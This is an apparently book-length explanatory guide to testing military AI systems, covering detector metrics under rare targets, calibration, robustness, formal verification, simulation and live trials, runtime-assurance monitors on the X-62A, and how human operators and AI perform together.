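Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Testers run it on 1,000 images, half of which show a target, and then on 10,000 images from an ordinary patrol, of which only 1 in 200 shows a target.

| | Balanced set | Patrol set |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a target | 500 | 50 |
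| Images without one | 500 | 9,950 |
| True positives | 450 | 45 |
| False negatives | 50 | 5 |
| False positives | 10 | 199 |
| True negatives | 490 | 9,751 |
| Precision | 97.8% | 18.4% |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 98.0% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but on patrol more than four out of five of its reports are false. At one image per second, the operator would get a false alarm about every 50 seconds. Accuracy is still higher on the patrol set, because most images are empty and the detector is right about most of those. A model that never reported anything would have an accuracy of 99.5 per cent there.

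Testers can measure recall on a set with many targets, which is the only affordable way to see enough of them, as long as those targets resemble the ones in the field. They should not quote the precision from that set. They should calculate it for the share of images, p, that they expect to contain a target:

Precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

For the patrol, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000, to bring precision up to 90 per cent. The balanced set has only 500 empty images and could not reliably distinguish such a rate from zero. So the test data also need many thousands of ordinary empty images, with the farm machinery, sheds and shadows that the drone will fly over. (How many images a given level of confidence requires is a matter for the trials of the integrated system.)

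Labelling errors also do more damage when targets are rare. If labellers wrongly mark 1 per cent of the empty patrol images as showing a target, they add about 100 false targets to the 50 real ones. A perfect detector would find the 50 real targets but appear to miss the 100 false ones, so its measured recall would be only 33 per cent.

Developers can trade recall against precision by moving the threshold at which the model reports a target. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical agent detector whose maker is rewarded for catching attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms may make the device unusable. Some developers optimise the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that gives them equal weight. A model with 95 per cent precision and 70 per cent recall has the same F1 score, 0.81, as one with 70 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall. The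 first misses 30 per cent of the targets, while 30 per cent of the second model's reports are false. A commander will rarely consider the two equally good, so the users should help choose the balance before training starts.

### Confidence scores and subgroups

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each report. The scores are calibrated if reports with a score of 0.9 are right about 90 per cent of the time. (Calibrated trust is a different matter, which concerns the users.) To check this, testers group the reports by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. Say that 500 reports have a score of 0.9 and 80 per cent of them are correct, 300 have a score of 0.7 and 65 per cent are correct, and 200 have a score of 0.5 and half are correct. The error is

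0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.065

In use, a unit that acts only on scores of 0.9 would expect one false report in ten and get two.

Calibration also depends on how common targets are. On a balanced set, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a target is there. On the patrol, the odds before looking at the image are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of only 9 to 199, a probability of 4.3 per cent. A model calibrated on balanced data will be far too confident on patrol unless the developer corrects its scores for the rarity of targets.

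Subgroup testing repeats the measurements for each terrain, vehicle type, distance or viewpoint. It can reveal faults that don't show in a good overall score, as with the detector that found 95 per cent of vehicles overall but 20 per cent in fog. Subgroup results can also change which model a buyer should choose. When Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities, the detectors improved on aerial images but got worse on ground-level ones. The overall scores fell because 80 per cent of the test frames were ground-level. A buyer choosing a detector for a drone by overall score alone would have rejected the better models.

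Adding training data for some groups can reduce accuracy on the others. Shaya trained a model to recognise vehicles in radar images and tested it at a viewing angle 45 degrees away from the nearest one in the training data. It recognised 22.4 per cent of the images. When the training data included images at the test angle for all but a few vehicle types, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 per cent. The model assigned most of their images to types it had seen at that angle. An army could create the same problem by collecting images of its own vehicles from every side but of the enemy's from only one.

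### From familiar to unfamiliar conditions

In a basic robustness test, testers take images that the model handles correctly and degrade them step by step. As blur increases, recall might fall from 90 to 88 to 85 per cent and then to 52. Testers look for this sudden drop, which gives the programme a limit for the operating envelope. CDAO's framework also includes metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the input does. A mirror image of a truck is still a truck, so if the detector marks the truck in the original frame but not in the flipped one, testers have found a fault without needing a label.

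Weather is harder to add convincingly to a finished image. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) instead simulated six aerial datasets, each with different weather, and supplied a baseline detector for each and further test sets of mixed weather. Testers can then compare each detector's results in the weather it was trained on with its results in weather it has not seen. To test new vehicle types, they can leave one type out of training and then show it to the model. A classifier with a fixed list of ten vehicles will normally choose one of the ten, and the worst result is a wrong name given with high confidence.

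Models differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose on unfamiliar data. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding surface landmines from drones and ground vehicles, every detector lost accuracy. The one that held up best fell from 0.880 to 0.799 on the benchmark's main score. Many fast detectors that did well on familiar data lost considerably more, and larger versions were not consistently better than small ones.

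Shaya's November 2026 evaluation of radar image recognition reports a much steeper fall and some evidence about its causes. It begins with MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years. A modern network identified 99.1 per cent of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around where the vehicle had been, and retrained the network. It still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

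The training and test images in MSTAR were taken at different angles, so a check for images that appear in both sets would find none. But the ground around each vehicle contains much of the information needed to identify it. The experiment measures how much the original network could have gained from using the ground, not how much it relied on it.

To test the effect of a change of scene, Shaya used a newer set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes the set, whose makers placed the vehicles off-centre to make the task harder. Shaya trained the network on 19,584 images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on 77,791 images from a factory area, a town and woodland. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

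| Input in training and testing | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Accuracy on whole images fell by 74 percentage points. Removing the background improved accuracy in the new scenes, so the background had been causing some of the errors there, but most of the loss remained. A second network, pretrained on about 180,000 other radar images, did no better, with an accuracy of 16.8 per cent.

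The drop is probably larger than it would be in a well-run programme. The score on familiar scenes comes from images held back from the training scenes, and Shaya also used those images to choose the best version of the network. The bare-soil scene contains only 11 of the vehicle types, so the network saw the other 29 only on sandstone. But published results for other networks on the same split range from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent, so the poor score in new scenes is not limited to one model. Testers can copy the method with little effort by blanking out the vehicles in their own data, retraining the model and measuring how much of the score remains.

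Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detectors, all trained only on civilian data, on the ordinary camera footage from France and Norway. The project had kept this footage private, so no public model could have trained on it. The best detector reached nearly 30 per cent average precision, a score that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. The study has no comparable score on familiar images, so the size of the drop is unknown, but the researchers concluded that training on military data is still crucial.

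### Retrained and compressed versions

Seif and colleagues list several reasons why training runs on the same data produce different models, including random starting values, the order in which the model sees the examples, and differences between software versions. The models' average scores may still barely differ. Shaya trained each network three times, and in the test with new scenes the standard deviation of the results was 0.1 points in familiar scenes and 0.8 points in new ones. Three runs are few, but the results suggest that models that look identical on familiar data can differ more on new data.

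Testers will notice this kind of variation when two versions with equal scores disagree about particular images. Test results therefore apply only to the exact parameter file that was tested. If the developer retrains the model, even without changing anything, the new file needs its own test.

Compression changes the file as well. A model with 50 million parameters takes up 200 megabytes if each parameter uses 32 bits. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits reduces that to 50 megabytes, which may fit the drone's small processor. The rounding shifts the model's scores slightly, so targets that scored just above the threshold, often small, distant or partly hidden vehicles, can drop below it.

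The manual requires evaluators to consider such effects. The best check is to run both versions on the same images and count the disagreements, because a small drop in the total can conceal a large drop for some vehicles. Suppose the original finds 900 of 1,000 vehicles and the compressed version finds 890. The compressed version may have missed 40 that the original found, and found 30 that the original missed. If 35 of those 40 were among the 100 most distant vehicles, and none of the 30 were, recall at long range could have fallen from 60 per cent to 25.

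### What formal verification can prove

A test covers the inputs that testers try. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a statement holds for every input in a defined set. Take a network so small that it only calculates a danger score, 3a − 2b + 0.5, where a is anywhere between 0.6 and 0.7 and b between 0.2 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is

3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.7

If the alarm sounds at 1.5, it will sound for every combination of a and b in those ranges. Testing could not establish this by trying them all.

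A real network repeats such sums over many layers. In a common design, each neuron passes on a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero. Carrying the highest and lowest values through the layers is quick, but the range widens at each step and may end up too wide to prove anything. An exact method has to consider both cases for every neuron whose result could be positive or negative. Fifty such neurons give 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion. Good solvers can skip most of them, but the work can still grow very fast with the size of the network. The guidebook cites a tool that in 2018 verified safety properties of a network of 10,000 neurons, which is large enough for some safety-critical uses but orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

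Besides the obstacle of size, testers have trouble defining what they want to prove. They would like to prove that the vehicle detector never misses a truck in fog, but nobody has a formula that picks out all images of trucks in fog. They can define much narrower properties, such as that the detector's mark on one particular frame stays in place if no pixel changes by more than 2 of its 256 shades. A proof of that covers an enormous number of variations that all look the same to a person, but it does not cover the next frame or establish that the original mark was right. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, and a proof about the original model does not carry over to a retrained or compressed one.

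Verification works better when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning, such as distance, bearing and speed. Engineers can then state which outputs would be dangerous and try to prove that the network never produces them. They can also verify the ordinary software around a model, including the programs that prepare its data. On the drone, they are more likely to get a useful proof for the simple monitor that enforces a minimum height than for the detector.

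## Testing the integrated system in simulation and live trials

A model that passes tests on stored images can still fail once engineers connect it to a camera, a processor, other models and the software that acts on its output.

Processing delay can cause location errors in an integrated system. Suppose a drone's vehicle detector takes 0.8 seconds to process a frame while the drone flies at 30 metres per second. The software calculates the vehicle's location by combining the detector's mark on the image with the drone's position. If it uses the drone's position when the result comes out instead of when the camera took the frame, the coordinates are 0.8 × 30 = 24 metres off. A test of the model alone would count the result as correct because the mark is in the right place in the image.

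An error in another model can also cause the software to discard a correct detection. The software might discard any mark longer than 12 metres, because few vehicles are that long. To convert pixels to metres, it needs the drone's altitude, which a second model estimates. If the estimate is 150 metres when the true altitude is 100, the software calculates the length of a 9-metre tank as 13.5 metres and discards the mark.

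Control software has to act on detections that are never fully certain. A drone might be programmed to turn and follow a vehicle whenever its detector's score exceeds 0.5. A truck half hidden by trees may score 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 in successive frames, so the drone starts turning, stops and starts again. Engineers can make the drone wait for three scores above 0.5 in a row, but at five frames per second this adds at least 0.4 seconds of delay.

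The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, published in September 2025, covers systems that act physically, such as a drone that turns by itself, but not aids that only inform a human decision. It advises test teams to alternate between methods that cover many conditions, such as fast simulation, and methods that reproduce a few conditions accurately, such as live trials. The accurate methods then serve as a check on the broad ones.

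### Finding the hazards

Analysts use conventional hazard analysis to find parts that can break, but nothing broke in the examples above. With system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they examine commands and feedback to find how a command could be unsafe even if every part works as designed.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied the method to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a jet into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. They listed five losses to avoid, from death or injury to mission failure, and six hazards that could lead to them, such as flying too close to another aircraft. They turned each hazard into a constraint on the system, then drew a diagram of the control structure, from the ground station down to the network, and used it to look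 for unsafe commands.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the drone's command to descend for a closer look, the analysis might produce these entries:

| Fault in the command | Unsafe result | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given in the wrong situation | The drone descends onto a power line | The map lacks the line | Simulated approaches over unmapped wires |
| Not given when needed | The drone loses the vehicle in haze | The score wavers around the threshold | Replayed video with increasing haze |
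| Too early or too late | The drone descends after passing the vehicle | The processor slows down when hot | A heated processor on a laboratory bench |
| Too long or too short | The drone sinks below its minimum height | The altitude reading freezes | A frozen reading, first in simulation and then at a safe height |

Hobbs and colleagues also collected 14 common causes from interviews, including a distracted pilot, a lost data link and turbulence from another jet. A GPS dropout could contribute to three of their six hazards, which makes it an obvious fault to inject in testing.

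STPA gives testers a reasoned list of things to try, but it doesn't assign probabilities, and the list is limited to what the analysts can imagine. Have Leash was a planning exercise, so it produced no flight results that could reveal hazards missing from the list.

### From simulation to live trials

The tests then move from simulated conditions to real ones.

| Stage | Main costs | What it can show | What it leaves out |
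|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Detailed models and specialist staff at the start; little per run | Behaviour in thousands of conditions, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulator's builders omitted or got wrong |
| Hardware in the loop | A laboratory rig; runs only at real-time speed | Delay, overheating, crashes, faulty data | Real light, weather and vibration |
| Surrogate platform | A substitute aircraft and its crew | The AI software's behaviour in real air | The final aircraft's handling and sensors |
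| Live-virtual-constructive | Range time and a network that links real and simulated participants | Encounters too large or risky to stage | How real sensors see the simulated participants |
| Full live trial | Aircraft, crews, targets and range; few runs per day | Whether the whole chain works, and whether the simulator was right | Most rare failures |

**Pure simulation** is the only stage that can easily provide thousands of runs. Three thousand 20-minute flights would take one drone 500 days at six flights a day, but a simulator running 50 times faster than real time would finish them in 20 hours. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, some decision software runs properly only in real time, and the programme would then need 50 computers to finish as quickly. The guidebook recommends running the exact software that will fly, on a government-owned simulator that the developer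 does not control. It also recommends using software to vary the weather, terrain and sensor noise automatically, because people writing scenarios by hand tend to overlook unusual combinations.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers put the drone's real computer on a bench and feed it simulated sensor signals. They can measure how long each decision takes, then cut the video link, fill the memory or send an impossible altitude and see whether the system recovers. They should also record the system's perception and planning outputs at each moment. With a log of the time of each frame, the detector's score and the resulting command, they could find out within minutes why the reported coordinates were 24 metres off.

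**Surrogate platforms.** A surrogate carries the AI software before the final aircraft is ready, or while a crash would still cost too much. The guidebook suggests starting with simulated physics and moving up through small drones to a jet. Even a foam hobby aircraft, at the low end of the range, can supply realistic movements. The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, is at the high end. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that it takes too much money and time to support the Air Force's plans for more than 1,000 uncrewed wingmen.

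**Live-virtual-constructive trials** combine real systems with real crews (live), people operating simulators (virtual) and computer-generated participants (constructive). For Have Leash, the planners could replace the lead aircraft with a simulator on the ground that sent a simulated position to the real wingman. The programme would then pay to fly one aircraft instead of two, and the two could not collide. But the simulated signals bypass the system's sensors, so a simulated tank can appear in a drone's data without testing its camera.

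Even full live trials are not fully realistic, mainly for safety reasons. The Have Leash trials allowed flights only by day, in good weather and without an adversary. Seif and colleagues warn that controlled conditions may miss the complications of real operations and that small samples make results hard to generalise.

### Validating the simulator

To validate a simulator, testers use it to predict the results of live runs, carry out the runs and compare the results with the predictions. They cannot use the runs that engineers used to tune the simulator, for the same reason that they cannot test a model on its training images.

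The Department of Defense guidebook says this comparison should cover the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose a simulated drone needs 40 metres on average to stop, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the real one needs 41 metres, with a standard deviation of 6. The averages are close, but if stopping distances follow a normal distribution, fewer than one simulated stop in a million will exceed 50 metres, compared with about one real stop in 15. A simulator like this could help engineers estimate battery use, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide how far the drone should stay from a building.

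Testers can also compare one simulator with a more detailed one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, a 2024 simulation study, developed a collision monitor on a simple aircraft model. It then tried the monitor on a detailed model of the X-62A, built from flight-test data, with a neural network flying the simulated aircraft. Agreement between two models is useful, but both may omit the same real-world effect.

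### How many runs are enough

The calculation that gave 29 vehicles for the detector also works for whole missions. If a system succeeds with probability R in each run, it will succeed n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. To demonstrate reliability R with confidence C, testers need enough failure-free runs to bring Rⁿ down to 1 − C:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

They round the result up.

| Reliability | Confidence | Runs with no failures | Runs if one failure is allowed |
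|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 45 | 77 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A live programme can include 45 runs and perhaps 299, but rarely 2,995. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, the conditions are representative and the software does not change.

Independence fails when runs share a flight. Suppose a drone makes 300 approaches in 30 flights of ten, and approaches in the same flight share the weather, the light and any fault in the camera. Statisticians describe the similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the results in a flight are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m runs per flight, n runs are worth roughly

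n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, the 300 approaches are worth about 81, enough to demonstrate a reliability of 96 per cent instead of 99. The programme would need about 1,100 approaches to make up the difference, or far fewer if it spread them over more flights.

Extra runs do not help if the conditions are unrepresentative. If all 299 runs took place in clear weather, the drone might still fail every time in fog. If a tenth of real missions are in fog, its overall reliability could then be as low as 0.9 × 99, or about 89 per cent. To claim 99 per cent reliability in fog as well, testers need another 299 runs in fog.

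Strictly, the count of failure-free runs restarts at zero after a software change. If 300 such runs are split equally across three versions, the current version has only 100, which is enough to demonstrate 97 per cent reliability. Testers can keep earlier results if they can show that the change could not have affected them. They may be able to show this for a new radio driver, but hardly ever for a retrained model.

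### Choosing which runs to make

Testers also have to choose the conditions for each run. Four methods help with different parts of this problem.

A **designed experiment** changes several factors together to measure their effects. For example, a drone might fly at 10 or 30 metres per second, with a processor that takes 0.2 seconds when cool and 0.8 seconds when hot. The processing delay causes a position error of 2 metres when the drone is slow and the processor is cool. Raising only the speed increases the error to 6 metres, and heating only the processor increases it to 8. When the drone is fast and the processor is hot, the error is 24 metres, twice the 12 metres predicted by adding the two separate increases. A designed experiment includes that combination, while testing one factor at a time misses it. With ten factors at two settings each, a well-chosen 32 of the 1,024 combinations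 can separate the effect of each factor from the effects of pairs. The method works best where performance varies smoothly, and a trained model's performance may not.

**Combinatorial coverage** aims to find faults that occur only when particular settings are combined. Ten factors with four settings each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. There are only 720 pairs of settings, though, because there are 45 pairs of factors and each has 16 pairs of settings. Each run covers 45 of the 720, and a few dozen well-chosen runs cover them all. Covering every set of three settings takes at least 64 runs, and in practice more. Coverage is a poor measure of reliability, because most pairs appear only once or twice. If fog and a hot processor together cause a failure 30 per cent of the time, a single run with both conditions will miss it 70 per cent of the time.

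**Adaptive search** uses each result to choose the next run. Suppose the drone keeps track of a vehicle when visibility is 8 kilometres and loses it when visibility is zero. Testers try 4 kilometres, then 2 or 6 depending on the result, and keep halving the remaining range. Eight runs locate the boundary to within about 31 metres, whereas testing at intervals of that size would take about 256 runs. This simple version requires repeatable results and a single boundary. The tools in the Department of Defense guidebook search many factors at once for places where the output changes rapidly, and testers can then check those places in live trials. Because such a search chooses runs in order to find failures, 40 failures in 200 runs would not mean that 20 per cent of missions will fail.

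**Bayesian pooling** combines simulated and live results. Say the drone succeeds in 980 of 1,000 simulated runs and 27 of 30 live ones. Counting all runs equally gives a success rate of 97.8 per cent. If each simulated run counts for a twentieth of a live one, the simulation contributes 49 successes and 1 failure, and the estimate is

(49 + 27) / (50 + 30) = 95 per cent

The live runs alone give 90 per cent. A full analysis would add a starting assumption and a range around the estimate. Because the weight has a large effect, testers should set it from earlier validation of the simulator, before they see the new live results. In this example they should also question the simulator, because if the true success rate were 98 per cent, three or more failures in 30 live runs would happen only about 2 per cent of the time.

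A programme with a limited budget would do well to run the coverage set and the search in simulation, where failures do little harm, and to divide its live runs between a designed experiment and the worst cases the search found.

### Runtime assurance

No affordable number of runs can rule out very rare failures. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Runtime assurance reduces the burden, because its simple monitor is easier to verify than the AI. It typically works like this:

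1. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, along with the AI's next command.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path if a backup manoeuvre, such as levelling off or turning away, began now.
3. It finds the smallest margin to any safety limit along that path.
4. If the margin is large enough, it passes on the AI's command. Otherwise it adjusts the command or replaces it with the backup manoeuvre.
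5. It repeats the calculation continuously and returns control when the margin recovers.

Suppose the drone must stay above 50 metres. It is descending at 8 metres per second and can slow its descent by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 8² / (2 × 4) = 8 metres to stop descending. If the motors take half a second to respond, it will fall 4 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor therefore has to act by the time the drone reaches 62 metres. A monitor whose model left out the delay would act at 58 metres, and the drone would sink to 46 metres.

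Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flight tests of such a monitor, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. Guardrails calculates the margin as

margin = min{ smallest h along the backup path, h_b at the end of the path }

Here h is positive while the aircraft is within its limits, and h_b is positive once it reaches a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails gradually blends the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. The turn's radius is V² / (g × tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to start turning at least that far away.

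The team flew 14 test points in five flights in September 2024. A human pilot, rather than an AI, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails prevented both. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the aircraft's slightly late response to the corrected commands caused the measured g-force to exceed its limit by fractions of a g.

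A monitor can fail in other ways. Its model of the aircraft may be wrong, for example after icing or damage. Its backup manoeuvre may avoid the ground but lead into another aircraft. It may intervene when there is no danger and spoil the mission. It can enforce only the limits it measures, so a minimum-height monitor would not respond if the detector marked a bus as a tank.

Sensors shared by the AI and its monitor are a particular risk because one bad signal can mislead both. Suppose the AI would break a limit in 1 flight in 100 and the monitor fails to stop it 1 time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, an unstopped breach happens once in 100,000 flights. But if 1 in 20 of the AI's errors comes from a bad GPS signal that also misleads the monitor, it happens about once in 2,000 flights. Testers therefore need to corrupt the monitor's own inputs, and to test it with a scripted controller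 that deliberately approaches the limits, as Hobbs and colleagues planned. The Department of Defense guidebook allows weaker evidence for certifying the AI if a validated monitor is on board, but this is reasonable only for the dangers the monitor covers.

### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A, a two-seat aircraft that AI software can fly and that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme to test AI agents in close-range air combat (dogfights).

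The agents first taught themselves in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the developers added them before the live flights. In December 2022 the agents flew the real aircraft against simulated opponents with simulated weapons (MilitaryLeak, 2023, reposting DARPA's announcement). DARPA (2023) found no major problems but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

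The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). During the campaign the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, as Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported for the Air Force. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average. Engineers could also exchange one AI algorithm for another within minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. (Kohler gives 21 flights as the total, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights.)

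In the dogfights, the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots. It started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time. Hobbs and colleagues also describe the aircraft's automatic safety trips, which return control to the safety pilot if an experiment leaves a restricted part of the flight envelope. Because the pilots had so little time to react, the gradual build-up and the automatic trips probably mattered at least as much as the pilots' ability to disconnect the AI.

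The safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, declined to say how often the AI won, and told Defense News that the purpose was to show "we can safely test these AI agents". The flights support that claim, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without a takeover would show with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 87 per cent of flights need no takeover. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that, by May 2025, the work had not covered real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air combat.

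The Air Force has since begun to fill the first of these gaps. In December 2025, it announced new sensors and computers for the aircraft (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing*, 2025). In April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). The target was a T-38 jet trainer (Ryan, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, 2026). The figure of 27 counts only successful intercepts, so calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

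A parallel series of tests put another company's AI agent on the aircraft and tried stricter safety rules to keep the agent within limits set by its users. The team finished the ground testing for both series within three months, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The aircraft is due to receive a radar later.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The Air Force has converted a group of these jets, and DARPA plans to fly several together in more complex, longer-range combat scenarios. James Valpiani, the DARPA programme manager at the time, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

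## Testing the people and the system together

Programmes often rely on an operator to catch an AI model's mistakes. The earlier comparison of two systems assumed that a gun crew would catch 45 of the 50 errors its target-recognition system makes each month. If the crew catches only 10, undetected errors rise from 5 to 40, even though the model, camera and software are unchanged. Only a test with real crews can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

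Policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but a programme can formally meet that rule with an operator who prevents very few errors. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the US Army's Patriot air defence system. Hawley writes that officials consider the requirement for "positive human control" met even if it means little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

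### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on Patriot, describes how this bias leads users to monitor a system less carefully and accept its recommendations without thinking. Long periods without a fault encourage both. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

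Users can also trust a system too little. An air defence crew that insists on checking every engagement during a mass missile attack may run out of time. Browne and Bailey note that military users have trusted automation both too much and too little, depending on how the system was presented to them and what feedback it gave.

Calibrated trust, which means relying on a system neither too much nor too little, depends on the situation. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time at noon and 70 per cent at dusk. A crew that accepts 95 per cent of the detector's marks at both times relies on it too much at dusk, even if the crew's trust looks reasonable on average.

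### What to measure

Testers need to observe what users do as well as ask them whether they trust the system. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems warns that evaluating people and machines as a team takes more than questionnaires. Operators who are new to a system often "don't know what they don't know", as Hawley puts it, so they cannot report the faults they missed.

| Measure | How testers obtain it | Hypothetical result |
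|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct advice | Compare users' decisions with the known answers | 98% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | The same, for the AI's errors | 50% |
| Time to notice a fault | Record when the fault starts and when the user first responds | Median of 7 seconds |
| Workload | Users' ratings, physiological readings, performance on a second task | Second task abandoned when 12 vehicles appear |
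| Ability to predict the system | Pause the scenario and ask what the system will do next | 80% correct in normal conditions, 35% in fog |
| Ability to stop the system | Count the interventions that succeed before the deadline | 14 of 20 |

The first two measures have to stay separate because users with the same overall acceptance rate can get different results. Suppose a user accepts 98 per cent of an AI's correct answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, this user accepts 93.2 per cent of its answers overall. A second user also accepts 93.2 per cent, but chooses which ones to reject at random. In a choice between two options, the first user ends up with the right answer 93.2 per cent of the time and the second only 84.6 per cent.

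Average reaction times can be misleading because they leave out the cases where users never react. If a crew notices three faults after 4, 6 and 8 seconds and misses a fourth, its average is 6 seconds, which is within a 7-second deadline. But the crew met that deadline for only two of the four faults.

The Department of Defense manual on AI requires evaluators to consider how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. Evaluators must also consider whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual describes workload as the amount of work the *system* can handle, so a test team that follows the wording literally could overlook the user's workload.

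The focus of testing depends on who makes the decision. Where a person must approve each action, the guidebook recommends concentrating on whether the interface presents the recommendation well enough for an informed choice. Where a person only supervises, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the supervisor, and whether the supervisor responds effectively. Taking back control can itself be dangerous. The guidebook describes a hazard analysis of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. Experts carried out the analysis after the mandatory safety reviews and found 50 more safety-critical issues, including ambiguous procedures for transferring control between the human and the machine. The team made 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

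### When checking by a human makes results worse

Take an AI that chooses between two answers, such as "military" and "civilian", and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its users wrongly override 2 per cent of its correct answers and catch a share, d, of its errors. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one. The accuracy of the team is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × d = 0.882 + 0.1d

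If users catch half of the AI's errors (d = 0.5), the team is right 93.2 per cent of the time. If they catch 10 per cent, the team is right 89.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. Overriding correct answers lowers the team's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, so users have to catch 18 per cent of the AI's errors to match the AI alone.

The break-even share rises as the AI improves, because the users have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. For an AI with accuracy a, whose users wrongly override a share f of its correct answers, it is

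d = a × f / (1 − a)

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of errors users must catch when f is 2% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 99% | Impossible: catching every error still gives only 98.0% |

A programme that improves its model has to test its users again with the new version, because users who made the old version more accurate may make the new one less accurate.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some may matter more to a commander than others. In 1,000 decisions with d at 0.1, users correct 10 of the AI's errors and change 18 correct answers to wrong ones. If the 10 were civilian vehicles that the AI had marked as military, and the 18 were military vehicles that the crew let pass, the commander might well prefer the team even though it is less accurate than the AI alone. Testers should therefore report d and f separately for each type of error. With more than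 two possible answers, they should also check what users choose after rejecting the AI's answer, since the replacement may be wrong too.

### Designing a sound trial

A trial needs three conditions: people working without the AI, the AI working alone, and both together. Testers need the first two to tell whether the AI helps its users and whether the users help the AI. Scenarios should be equally difficult in each condition. If the same crews work with and without the AI, testers should vary the order so that practice does not favour one condition.

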